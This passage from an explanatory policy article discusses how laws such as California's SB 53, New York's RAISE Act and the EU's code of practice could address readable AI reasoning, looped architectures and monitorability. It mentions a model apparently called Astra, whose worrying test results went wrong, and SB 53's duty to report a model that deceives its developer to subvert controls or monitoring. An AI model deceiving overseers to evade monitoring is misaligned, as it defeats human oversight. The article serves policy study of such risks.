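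Regulators could ban looped transformers or require a minimum monitorability score. A ban would be fairly easy to define, but if OpenAI is right about the causes it has ruled out, a ban might not have prevented much of what went wrong with Astra. A ban could also block better methods. Korbak and colleagues warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form might stop developers from supervising a model's reasoning in ways that improve its behavior. A minimum score would avoid both problems, but it would require a standard test that companies couldn't easily game, and nobody has one yet.

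Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building the means of verification now, before they know whether they will need a law. This would cost public money and might prove unnecessary. But if a cheaper form of latent reasoning appeared suddenly, a government without inspectors or tests would have to choose between trusting the companies and banning an architecture it couldn't detect.

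### What current AI laws require

Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly regulate plans and reports, not designs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model before releasing it. It doesn't require a particular architecture or readable reasoning. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

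SB 53 does deal with monitoring after something has gone wrong. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The duty excludes behavior that researchers provoke in a test designed for that purpose. OpenAI's most worrying results came largely from such tests, so they probably wouldn't have triggered the duty.

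California could still help to enforce a norm on readable reasoning, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI quantified the limit it has promised and included it in the framework, the state could fine it for exceeding that limit. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a cheaper architecture might save. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Companies therefore have little legal reason to make a precise promise.

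The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating architecture. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including a high-level description of the model's architecture. The code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but does not require it.

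Developers have mostly asked governments for rules on disclosure. Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability, for instance, called for companies to disclose their safety practices, not for limits on how they build their models. The EU's approach shows the value and the weakness of such rules. If OpenAI has described Astra in a report to the AI Office, European officials may already know whether it has a looped architecture. But the public can't find out from them, and the code doesn't give officials an agreed level of monitorability to judge the answer against.
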